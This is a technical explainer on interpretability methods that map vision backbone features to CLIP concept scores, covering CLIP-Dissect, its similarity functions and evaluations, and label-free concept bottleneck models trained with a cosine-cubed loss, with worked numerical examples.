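# Learning a mapping from vision backbone features to CLIP concept scores

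## Backbone features, CLIP and concept scores

Mapping backbone features to CLIP concept scores is an interpretability method, used to help people understand how a trained model works. A vision model, such as one that sorts photographs of birds by species, turns each image into a long list of numbers without labels. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with their captions, can score how well an image fits any phrase, such as "a red head". The method trains a small layer, usually a linear one, to convert the vision model's numbers into scores like CLIP's, which people can read as a list of named properties.

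### What a backbone produces

The *backbone* is the vision model being interpreted, and its weights stay frozen. A common choice is ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, ResNet-50 computes 2,048 numbers, called *features*, just before its classification layer. That layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum.

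Training rewards only correct class predictions, so it doesn't push a single number (a "neuron") to match anything a person has a word for, though some neurons do. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that respond to curves at a particular angle or to dogs' heads in any pose. They also described one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite that neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't responding to some subtle look the three share.

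Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation based on small networks with synthetic data. A network with more properties to represent than neurons can store them as overlapping combinations of neurons, provided each property occurs only rarely. One neuron then helps represent several properties. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, looked for the effect in ResNet-50. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, then tested whether the patches fell into distinct clusters with different class labels and different names. Channels in the network's last block, whose averages are the features, scored substantially higher on this index than channels in the block before. The clustering and naming both relied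 on CLIP, so the index partly reflects what CLIP can tell apart. But pasting a patch that matched one of the clusters into an image also raised the ResNet channel's own activation more than pasting control patches did.

Newer backbones are no easier to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) split the neurons of six models into cleaner units using sparse autoencoders, which separate overlapping patterns of activity. They then asked people to click where in a new image a given unit would respond. On a scale where guessing scores 50, a conventional classifier scored 86 and DINOv2, a popular backbone trained without labels, scored 71.

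Olah and colleagues propose studying directions, meaning weighted sums of neurons, instead of individual neurons. A concept may be readable from a weighted sum of all 2,048 features even if no single feature encodes it, which is why a linear layer is the usual tool for mapping features to concepts.

### How CLIP scores an image against a phrase

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text, which they gathered from the internet using a list of 500,000 search terms. Each training batch contains 32,768 image-caption pairs. The encoders turn every image and caption in the batch into vectors of the same length, and CLIP computes the similarity of each image with each caption, about a billion combinations in all.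 It is trained to pick out each image's own caption from all the captions in the batch, and each caption's own image from all the images. This training makes the vectors of real pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

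CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so adding a new phrase takes one pass through the text encoder. Users normally place the phrase in a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", because CLIP was trained mostly on whole sentences and because a single word can be ambiguous (ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds). To classify an image, they choose the class name with the highest similarity to it. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

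A *concept*, in this field, is a short phrase for something visible, and the *CLIP concept score* is the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the phrase. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, a method for naming single neurons, arranged these scores in a table with one row per image and one column per concept. This is the *score matrix P*. A miniature version, with invented values, looks like this:

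| Image | "a red head" | "stripes" | "wheels" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker on a trunk | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Zebra in long grass | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Fire engine | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The values are small and close together, as real ones are. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*. They never observed a negative cosine and generally saw values between roughly zero and 0.4. When Colin and colleagues scored people's descriptions against image crops, the results ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong images averaged 0.19. On that scale, the zebra's 0.31 for "stripes" is a strong match, and its 0.18 for "a red head" is what an unrelated phrase would get. The differences down a column are more informative than the absolute values, because CLIP's training only compares candidates within a batch. Each score measures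 a degree of resemblance, so the fire engine may well score higher for "a red head" because it is red, even though it has no head.

### Concept bottlenecks and the cost of labels

Much of the interest in such scores comes from the *concept bottleneck*, a classifier that computes concept scores and predicts the class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its name and modern form. One model in the paper grades arthritis from knee X-rays by estimating ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then computing the grade from those estimates. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that value, and the model recomputes the grade. In most later versions the second step is a single linear layer, the *final layer*, whose weights show how much each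 concept contributed to a decision.

All this requires training images labelled with the concepts. Koh and colleagues had 36,369 X-ray data points with radiologists' assessments, and few applications have comparable data. Their other test case was a public collection of 11,788 bird photographs, for which Caltech lists 312 yes-or-no attributes per image, or about 3.7 million answers in total. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and, because the individual answers were noisy, replaced them with the majority answer for each species. Every crow is therefore labelled as having black wings, even if the photograph doesn't show them.

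The work of labelling concepts by hand grows with the number of images times the number of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a bottleneck for ImageNet with 4,505 concepts. Labelling every image for every concept by hand would take close to six billion answers, whereas CLIP produces the scores by running each image and each phrase through an encoder once. But *AnyBottle* (2026) points out that bottlenecks built without human annotation typically use large vocabularies, which makes them harder to inspect. Correcting concepts is also less natural. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) observes that concepts learned from CLIP similarities are never yes-or-no labels, so a user who wants to overrule one has to supply a replacement number.

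### Why not use CLIP itself

If CLIP can score any phrase, one could drop the backbone and classify from CLIP's own scores, as some concept bottlenecks do. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), who compared several designs in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, note that the drawback is having to run CLIP on every new image.

A specialised backbone may also be more accurate. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP, used without any task-specific training, with a simple classifier trained on ResNet-50 features. CLIP was more accurate on 16 of 27 datasets, but it trailed by more than 10% on flower species and aircraft models, and it did poorly on satellite images, traffic signs and tumour detection in lymph node tissue. The gap can be wider in medical ultrasound. *Adapting Vision-Language Foundation Model for Next Generation Medical Ultrasound Image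 Analysis* (2025) reports that most CLIP variants performed near random guessing without training on the task, while ResNet18, a small conventional network, averaged 84.24% after training. These comparisons favour the backbone somewhat, since it had labelled examples and CLIP had none; with fine-tuning, CLIP variants reached comparable accuracy on the ultrasound images. A backbone can also be smaller than CLIP. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) paired backbones of about 25 million parameters with a CLIP model of about 80 million.

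But if CLIP can barely classify ultrasound images, its scores for the visual signs a radiologist would look for are suspect too, and the map would learn to copy those scores. CLIP's scores may therefore be least reliable in the fields where a specialised backbone is most useful.

A better reason to keep the backbone is that it may be the model someone wants to understand. That reason would hold however much CLIP improved. A hospital that already runs a classifier needs to know what that classifier responds to, but CLIP's scores for the same images are, by themselves, evidence only about the images and CLIP.

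### Two ways to build the map

One family of methods trains a separate output for each concept. A linear *projection layer* computes each output as a weighted sum of the features, with one weight per feature for each concept, so 2,048 features and 100 concepts require 204,800 weights. An output's values over a whole set of images form its *activation pattern*, and training adjusts the weights until this pattern resembles the concept's column of P. The label-free bottlenecks of Oikarinen and colleagues work this way. After training, the model runs without CLIP, but adding a concept requires a new column of P and training a new output.

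The other family of methods trains without concepts. It fits a *linear alignment*, a linear map with an added constant, that predicts CLIP's entire image vector from the backbone's features. The mapped features lie in the space that CLIP's image and text vectors share, so comparing them with a phrase takes one cosine similarity. Moayeri and colleagues call this text-to-concept. Once fitted, the map works for new phrases without further training, though CLIP's text encoder must turn each phrase into a vector.

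### Measuring a match

Both families need a measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree. The cosine works for any two lists of equal length, but it is misleading for raw columns of P. In the miniature table, "stripes" and "wheels" single out different images, yet the cosine between their columns is 0.92 because all the entries are positive and of similar size.

*Standardising* each list removes this effect. It subtracts the list's mean from every entry and divides by the standard deviation, so the result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The "stripes" column goes from 0.21, 0.31, 0.20 to −0.60, 1.41, −0.81. The cosine of two standardised lists is their *correlation*, which is −0.51 for "stripes" and "wheels". Correlation does not depend on level or scale. A neuron with the values 0.5, 2.0 and 0.2 on the three images correlates with "stripes" at more than 0.99, although its values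 are very different from CLIP's.

*R²* is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean, and it can fall below zero on new images. Unlike correlation, R² is lower when predictions have the wrong level or scale. For a straight line fitted to one predictor, R² on the fitting data equals the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained.

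A good figure on these measures answers only one of three questions that are easy to run together:

1. **Does the map reproduce CLIP's scores?** Correlation or R² on images that played no part in the training gives a direct answer.

2. **Are those scores right about the image?** A map can copy P faithfully and copy its mistakes along with it, such as a fire engine's partial credit for a red head. Checking this takes human labels. Debole and colleagues made the comparison on three datasets and found that supervision from models like CLIP can differ noticeably from expert annotation. They also found that bottlenecks often predict the right class from poor concepts, so high class accuracy is no substitute for the check.

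3. **Do the scores describe the backbone?** Suppose a backbone separates woodpecker species by the pattern on their wings and registers nothing about their heads. A linear map could still produce a good score for "a red head" by adding up the features that mark the red-headed species. The score would agree with CLIP and be true of the bird, and it would misdescribe what the backbone responds to. Nor can one assume that a good classifier has every relevant concept ready to be read off. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear readouts to an ordinary bird classifier, the readouts got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, against about 3% for models trained on the attributes from the start.

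## Naming an existing neuron by comparing it with CLIP scores

The simplest way to describe a backbone with CLIP's scores requires no training. One records how strongly each image in a set activates a neuron, then looks for the phrase whose CLIP scores are high on the images that activate it strongly. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does this for every neuron in a network. Only the label comes from CLIP, so a wrong label misdescribes the neuron without changing what it computes.

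### Three steps

CLIP-Dissect needs a backbone, a list of concepts and a set of *probe images*, which both the backbone and CLIP process. The probe images need no labels, and they don't have to show the listed concepts. The usual concept list is the 20,000 most common English words.

1. Run CLIP on the images and the concepts, and fill in the score matrix P.
2. Run the backbone on the same images and record the neuron's value for each one. This list is the neuron's activation pattern, q. A channel in a convolutional network produces a grid of values for each image, one per location, and CLIP-Dissect takes their mean.
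3. Compare q with every column of P, and label the neuron with the concept whose column is most similar.

The method is fast because it uses the same P for every neuron. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 took just under four minutes. MILAN, which trains a model to caption the images that activate a neuron most strongly, took 55 minutes. Network Dissection, which relies on images that people have labelled pixel by pixel, took more than four hours.

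### Four similarity functions

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "similar". Oikarinen and Weng tried four definitions.

*Cosine* compares q with the column directly. It performs poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 images of each class out of 50,000. For a neuron that detects one class, 99.9% of the terms in the cosine come from images of something else. (Cosine-cubed similarity, which later methods use for training, reduces the problem by amplifying extreme values.)

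*Rank reorder* ignores the size of CLIP's scores and uses only their order. It rearranges the neuron's values so that the image with the highest CLIP score gets the neuron's highest value, the next image gets the next value, and so on. The similarity is minus the distance between the rearranged list q′ and the real one:

sim = −‖q′ − q‖₃

The subscript means that the distance cubes the absolute differences, adds them up and takes the cube root. The neuron in the previous section had the values 0.5 on the woodpecker, 2.0 on the zebra and 0.2 on the fire engine. CLIP's scores for "stripes" put the three images in the same order, so rearranging changes nothing and the similarity is 0, the maximum. The scores for "wheels" put the fire engine first and the woodpecker last, so the rearranged values are 0.2 on the woodpecker, 0.5 on the zebra and 2.0 on the fire engine, and the similarity is −2.1.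 In the experiments, the calculation used only the 5% of images that activated the neuron most.

*WPMI*, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, also looks only at a set B of the neuron's strongest images, 28 in the experiments. It treats CLIP as a classifier that divides a probability of 1 among all the concepts for each image. If p(t | x) is the share that concept t gets on image x, then

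WPMI(t) = Σ log p(t | x) − λ log p(t), summed over the images in B

The first term is high when the concept fits all the images in B. The second subtracts the concept's average fit to the images that most strongly activate the layer's neurons, so a vague word that would suit any neuron scores lower. The constant λ sets the size of this penalty.

*SoftWPMI* removes the sharp boundary around B, since nobody knows how many images belong in it. Each image has a probability m(x) of belonging:

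SoftWPMI(t) = Σ log(1 − m(x)(1 − p(t | x))) − λ log p(t), summed over all probe images

An image with m = 0 adds log 1 = 0 to the score, and an image with m = 1 adds log p(t | x), as in WPMI. In the experiments, m fell from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and was 0 for the rest. This small difference in m matters because each p(t | x) is tiny when there are 20,000 concepts. The same rise in p(t | x) changes the score roughly 15 times as much on the strongest image as on the hundredth.

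### SoftWPMI on three images

The first step is to turn each row of the miniature table of scores into probabilities by multiplying the scores by 10, taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, as Oikarinen and Weng do. For the zebra, this gives 0.18 for "a red head", 0.66 for "stripes" and 0.16 for "wheels". For the woodpecker, it gives 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16.

The example neuron responds most strongly to the zebra, then to the woodpecker. Suppose m is 0.9 for the zebra, 0.4 for the woodpecker and 0 for the fire engine (invented values, spread out to make the effect visible). For "stripes", the zebra contributes 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.69 and the woodpecker contributes 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.70. Their product is 0.49.

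Calculating the penalty requires other neurons, so suppose the layer has just one more, with m = 0.9 for the woodpecker and 0.4 for the fire engine. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, SoftWPMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the first neuron's product to the average of the two neurons' products.

| Concept | Zebra | Woodpecker | Product | Other neuron's product | Average | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
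| "a red head" | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| "stripes" | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| "wheels" | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.09 |

The neuron gets the label "stripes". The penalty also changes the order of the rejected labels. "A red head" fits the neuron's images better than "wheels" does, but it ranks last because it fits the other neuron's images even better.

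### A test with known answers

A classifier's output neurons have true names to check labels against, unlike most neurons, because training ties each one to a class. Oikarinen and Weng therefore ran CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the list of concepts. Random guessing would name 0.1% of the neurons correctly. They used four sets of probe images, including CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and Broden (the pixel-labelled images used in Network Dissection). The table gives the percentage of neurons that received exactly the right name.

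| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation | ImageNet validation and Broden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5 | 5.7 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Rank reorder | 36.3 | 57.5 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 68.4 |
| WPMI | 23.8 | 47.1 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 61.2 |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 76.8 |

SoftWPMI is best on all four, and its lead over WPMI is widest on the probe images that differ most from ImageNet.

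The 95% is close to a best case. Output neurons are the easiest to name because each was trained to detect a class that people already have a word for, and here the right word was always on the list. When the list was the 20,000 English words instead, the average similarity between the chosen labels and the true names, as measured by a separate language model, dropped from 0.97 to 0.53. MILAN and Network Dissection scored about 0.3. Oikarinen and Weng also chose WPMI's settings based on their results on these same output neurons, which makes its figures slightly too favourable.

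### Naming herons from pictures of dolphins

CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect used its images to correctly name 46 of the 118 output neurons for dog breeds (39%) and 22 of the 59 for birds (37%). These rates are not far below the 46% it achieved over all 1,000 classes with the same images. Network Dissection could not have named any of the dog or bird neurons from these images, because it needs labelled examples of a concept.

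This works because an output neuron produces a value for every image. The images contain no herons, but some pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs activate the little blue heron neuron more than others do. CLIP's scores for "little blue heron" also vary across these pictures, and the two patterns agree well enough to single out that name. Both models treat some of the same non-herons as heron-like, even though ResNet-50 learned from class labels and CLIP from captions.

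In one respect this is good evidence about the backbone. CLIP-Dissect detects structure in a neuron's weaker responses as well as its strong response to, say, a heron. CLIP's scores follow that structure closely enough to do several hundred times better than guessing. This result also means that a probe set need not include everything a neuron might detect.

But the result also shows that a label can rest on weak evidence. Nobody could tell from the dolphins alone that this neuron detects herons; Oikarinen and Weng knew because it was an output neuron with a class name. A hidden neuron that responds to any curved, slate-blue shape might have much the same activation pattern on CIFAR-100, and CLIP-Dissect would then call it "little blue heron" too. Agreement between a neuron's activations and a concept's CLIP scores therefore doesn't show whether the neuron detects the concept or a feature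 that the concept's look-alikes share. CLIP-Dissect also doesn't signal when it fails, since it gave names to the 72 dog-breed neurons it got wrong.

### Hidden neurons

For neurons inside the network, Oikarinen and Weng relied on human judgement. They drew 500 random neurons, 50 from each of five layers in each of two networks, and two evaluators judged whether each label matched the ten images that activated the neuron most. The average score was 0.655, with "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The paper calls this a good match for 65.5% of neurons, which is slightly generous, because a neuron that both evaluators marked "maybe" counts as half a match. The score was 0.695 for the ResNet-50 layer whose averages are the features. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons and opposite answers for only 2.4%.

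In a larger study, paid online raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5. They gave labels drawn at random from the list an average of 2.61, so they were fairly lenient but clearly preferred the real labels.

A low similarity score from CLIP-Dissect is some indication that a label is bad. Neurons with a SoftWPMI above 0.16 averaged 0.75 in the 500-neuron rating, compared with 0.53 for those below it. About 78% of ResNet-50's neurons scored above this threshold.

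Some of the errors involve the same confusion as the imagined heron neuron. In an early layer of another ResNet, one neuron that probably detects stripes got the label "zebra", and one that probably detects blue got "underwater". CLIP-Dissect also missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng consider the method's main limitation to be that averaging over locations discards where in the image a neuron responds. They also expect it to work less well on subjects that CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical images, and on neurons too complicated to describe in a short phrase.

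In their pictures of individual neurons, the labels tended to fit images from a neuron's top 0.1% well but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%.

### Later tests

A rating based on ten top images can't detect that problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that such a rating measures only recall, the share of the neuron's strongest images that the label covers. In the paper's example, a neuron is active on pets but not on bears or flamingos. A rater who sees only its top images would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Oikarinen and Weng also created CLIP-Dissect, and the criticism applies to their earlier ratings.

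A better test includes images that barely activate the neuron. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested labels for 100 neurons from ResNet-50's last block and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. For each label, paid raters marked which of 90 images showed the concept. The researchers then estimated how strongly the concept's presence correlated with the neuron's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set.

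CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16, ranking second of five methods. Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to the full range of activations, scored 0.19. The other three, two of which use large language models, scored about 0.12. Half of the estimates behind these averages use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, as well as human answers. With human answers alone, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.12 on the transformer.

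These correlations are low. At 0.16, the label accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the neuron's activations. Raters got about 13% of answers wrong in a trial, which probably lowers every method's score. Polysemantic neurons also limit the scores, because no single phrase can cover everything they respond to. With SigLIP in place of the raters, Linear Explanations' correlation on the transformer rose from 0.30 to 0.35 when it could use about two concepts per neuron instead of one.

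Other tests use an image generator to make pictures of whatever the label names, then check whether the neuron responds to them. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, so chance is 0.5. In *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark built on this idea, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. But Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) noticed in *LINE* that the benchmark had added the ImageNet and Places365 class names to CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary. With the original 20,000 words, they measured CLIP-Dissect at 0.87 on ResNet-50, 0.74 on ViT-B/16 and 0.84 over six models. Their own method, in which a language model keeps proposing better labels, scored 0.95 overall.

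The ranking of methods depends on the networks and the vocabulary. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) covers 200 neurons in each of five ImageNet classifiers. On the older VGG networks, its new method often scored below CLIP-Dissect when the vocabulary was large.

AUC is also a lenient measure. It failed the sanity checks of Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, which test whether a score drops when a concept becomes much too narrow or too broad. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a generated picture only if it pushes the neuron above the threshold for the top 1% of its activations on the probe images. For CLIP-Dissect's labels on ResNet-50, 55% to 58% of pictures did so, depending on the vocabulary. Ji and colleagues' own method reached 86%, but it discards labels that do badly on this measure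 before taking the average. On a smaller ResNet trained on satellite images, CLIP-Dissect scored 43%. Some of that drop may be due to the image generator, since its pictures look quite unlike real satellite images.

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly neurons respond to pictures of what their labels name. On ResNet-50, pictures of CLIP-Dissect's labels activated the neurons at 31% of their maximum on average. Such figures are low partly because labels often name something that merely appears alongside what activates the neuron. In a sparse autoencoder, Bouanani and colleagues found a unit that responds to spider webs. Nearly all of the images that activate it most also contain a spider, so existing methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures of spiders activate it only weakly. Their method compares each strongly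 activating image with a similar one that leaves the unit inactive, and discounts what the two have in common. This raised the ResNet-50 average to 34%.

Labels can also change with the choice of probe images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resampled the probe images 100 times and relabelled ResNet-50 neurons each time. CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more than Network Dissection's and were more abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", although it also found some concepts that Network Dissection missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses location. A large vocabulary may also make labels less stable. In their analysis, the bound on the probability of picking the wrong concept grows when there are more candidates or when the best two are closer, and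 a list of 20,000 words contains many near-synonyms.

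## Training a projection layer with the cosine-cubed objective

CLIP-Dissect finds a name for an existing neuron, whereas the Label-free Concept Bottleneck Model, from Oikarinen and colleagues, trains an output of the projection layer to fit a name chosen in advance.

### From class names to concepts

The concepts come from GPT-3. For each class in a dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For a goldfish, the features included "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". GPT-3's answers vary, so they ran every prompt twice and pooled the results.

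ConceptNet, a knowledge graph used earlier as a source of concepts, works best with common single words and provides no concepts for species like the groove-billed ani. A bird classifier built on ConceptNet's concepts classified 2% of test images correctly, compared with 74% for one built on GPT-3's. On the other four datasets, GPT-3's advantage was at most about 1.5 percentage points.

Before training, four filters remove phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that mean almost the same as a class name, near-duplicates, and phrases with low CLIP scores even on their five highest-scoring images. The class-name filter prevents empty explanations, such as labelling an image "cat" because it shows a cat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the filters cut one list from 177 phrases to 147. The CLIP filter is meant to remove concepts that are missing from the images, but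 it only measures CLIP's response. It discarded "legs" and "long legs" from CIFAR-10, although the classes include horses and deer.

### Fitting the layer

The next step is to run every training image through the backbone and through CLIP, and store the backbone's features and the score matrix P. Training the projection layer requires only these stored results, which later models for the same dataset can reuse. This step takes most of the computing time. A full run on one graphics card took between a few minutes and 20 hours, depending on the dataset, but training took less than four hours once the results were stored.

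The projection layer is a matrix W_c with one row of weights per concept. Multiplying it by an image's features f(x) gives all the concept outputs at once:

f_c(x) = W_c f(x)

With 4,505 concepts for ImageNet and 2,048 features from ResNet-50, W_c has about 9.2 million weights. They start at random values, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight, adjusts them to lower the loss. Training stops when the similarity on separate validation images starts to fall, a sign that the layer has begun to overfit the training images. Early stopping matters most for small datasets. ImageNet has about 625 training images for each weight in a row of W_c, while the bird classifier, with 5,900 training images and 512 features, has about 12.

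### The loss, term by term

Let qᵢ be the activation pattern of output i over the training images, and pᵢ the column of P for the same concept. The loss is

L(W_c) = − Σ (q̄ᵢ³ · p̄ᵢ³) / (‖q̄ᵢ³‖ ‖p̄ᵢ³‖), summed over all concepts i

The bar means the values are standardised, and the exponent cubes each entry separately. The numerator multiplies the two cubed values for each image and adds up the products. The whole fraction is the cosine of the two cubed lists, called the cosine-cubed similarity. Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means a higher total similarity.

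Like a correlation, the loss doesn't depend on an output's scale or offset, because standardising removes both. Doubling all the weights in a row therefore has no effect on the loss, and neither would an added constant, so the layer doesn't need one. (Dividing by the standard deviation is in fact redundant, since the later division by the lengths would cancel any scale. Only subtracting the mean changes the result.)

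The raw outputs therefore have no natural unit. Before training the final layer, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise each output over the training images. In one of their examples, the model mistakes a strainer for a poke bonnet. Its output for "a hat" is 2.70, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the training average, not a CLIP cosine similarity. Setting this output to 0 corrects the prediction, but 0 represents an average image, which is not quite the same as an image without a hat.

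Each row of W_c appears in only one term of the sum, together with one column of P. The gradient for "stripes" therefore doesn't depend on "wheels", and training all the rows together is the same as training them one at a time, except that they share a stopping point. Adding a concept requires only training one new row and refitting the final layer. But the loss doesn't keep the outputs distinct, so if two concepts have similar columns, perhaps because they usually appear together, their rows can end up similar too. Some overlap is unavoidable on ImageNet, because the 4,505 outputs are weighted sums of only 2,048 features, so at least 2,457 of them must be exact weighted sums of the others.

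The formula also contains no class labels. Class information can still influence the projection, because the concept list comes from the class names and a backbone like ResNet-50 learned its features by predicting classes.

Without the cubes, the formula would be the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It also differs from the correlation between the cubed lists, because it doesn't subtract the mean again after cubing. The mean of the cubed values is the list's skewness, which is positive when a few images score far above the rest, as one would expect for a rare concept. Two lists skewed in the same direction therefore get a positive similarity even if they are unrelated. For example, if two independent outputs are each "on" for one image in ten, their standardised values are 3 when on and −1/3 when off. Their correlation is 0, but their cosine-cubed similarity is 0.10. A cosine-cubed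 similarity of 0.45 is therefore not comparable to a correlation of 0.45, and squaring it doesn't give a share of variance.

### What the cube does

Cubing gives extreme values more weight. An image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 3 × 3 = 9 to the sum used to compute a correlation, but 27 × 27 = 729 to the cubed sum. An image one standard deviation above the mean in both lists adds 1 to either sum. When a normally distributed list is compared with itself, fewer than 5% of the images are more than two standard deviations from the mean, but they contribute 26% of the ordinary sum and 78% of the cubed one.

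Cubing preserves the sign because the power is odd. Squaring would make an image far below average look the same as one equally far above it. Cubing gives weight to both ends of the scale, but for a rare concept the extreme values are mostly at the top.

An example with ten images and invented values shows how much this can matter. CLIP's scores for "stripes" have a mean of 0.20, and the "Centred" column gives each score's distance from that mean in units of 0.02. Outputs A and B contain the same ten centred numbers in different orders, so all three lists have the same mean and spread. The last two columns show what each image adds to the cubed sum.

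| Image | CLIP score | Centred | Output A | Output B | Cubed product, A | Cubed product, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.32 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 46,656 | 216 |
| Tiger | 0.28 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| Picket fence | 0.22 | 1 | −4 | 6 | −64 | 216 |
| Bookshelf | 0.22 | 1 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 64 |
| Fern | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0.18 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loaf of bread | 0.16 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −8 | 64 |
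| Teapot | 0.16 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 64 | 64 |
| Beach | 0.14 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 729 | 729 |
| Snowy field | 0.12 | −4 | 1 | −4 | −64 | 4,096 |
| **Total** | | | | | **51,402** | **5,514** |

Outputs A and B each match CLIP on six of the ten images. A matches on the zebra and the tiger but not on four of the others. B matches on the six lowest-scoring images but assigns the zebra's and the tiger's values to the picket fence and the bookshelf. Both have a correlation of 0.61 with CLIP's column, because their ordinary products add up to 54 out of a possible 88. For the cubed products, the possible total is 55,708, and the cosine-cubed similarity is 0.92 for A and 0.10 for B.

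Training with this loss therefore favours outputs like A, which pick out the clearest examples but are less accurate in the middle of the range. A ranks the picket fence last, although CLIP ranks it joint third, and this error barely changes the loss. Such errors could matter later because the final layer uses the whole range. For example, when the bird classifier recognises a red-headed woodpecker, a low value for "a rosy breast" is evidence for that class.

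The cube also magnifies CLIP's mistakes on the images it scores highest. In the example, the zebra alone supplies 91% of A's total. No single image dominates like this in a dataset of thousands, but a group of images that CLIP consistently scores too high could.

### Comparison with cosine and SoftWPMI

SoftWPMI was the best similarity function for naming neurons, but it doesn't work for gradient training. An image's contribution depends on its rank among the neuron's activations, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the ranks unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Cosine-cubed similarity is differentiable, so it can serve as the training objective.

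Oikarinen and colleagues repeated CLIP-Dissect's test on ResNet-50's output neurons to see whether cosine-cubed similarity also reflects what a neuron does. The table gives averages over the same four sets of probe images. The candidate labels were the class names for the first measure and the 20,000 English words for the second.

| Similarity function | Exactly right name (%) | Closeness to true name | Differentiable |
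|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 10.4 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Cosine-cubed | 63.3 | 0.45 | Yes |
| SoftWPMI | 76.8 | 0.45 | No |

Cosine-cubed does far better than cosine, and with the large vocabulary it matches SoftWPMI. It falls furthest behind SoftWPMI when the probe images differ from ImageNet. SoftWPMI's lead in exactly correct names was 8 points with ImageNet's validation images and 21 points with Broden.

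The table can't show how much of the improvement comes from cubing, because cosine-cubed both subtracts the mean from each list and cubes the values, while plain cosine does neither. An ordinary correlation, which subtracts the mean without cubing, would have separated the two effects.

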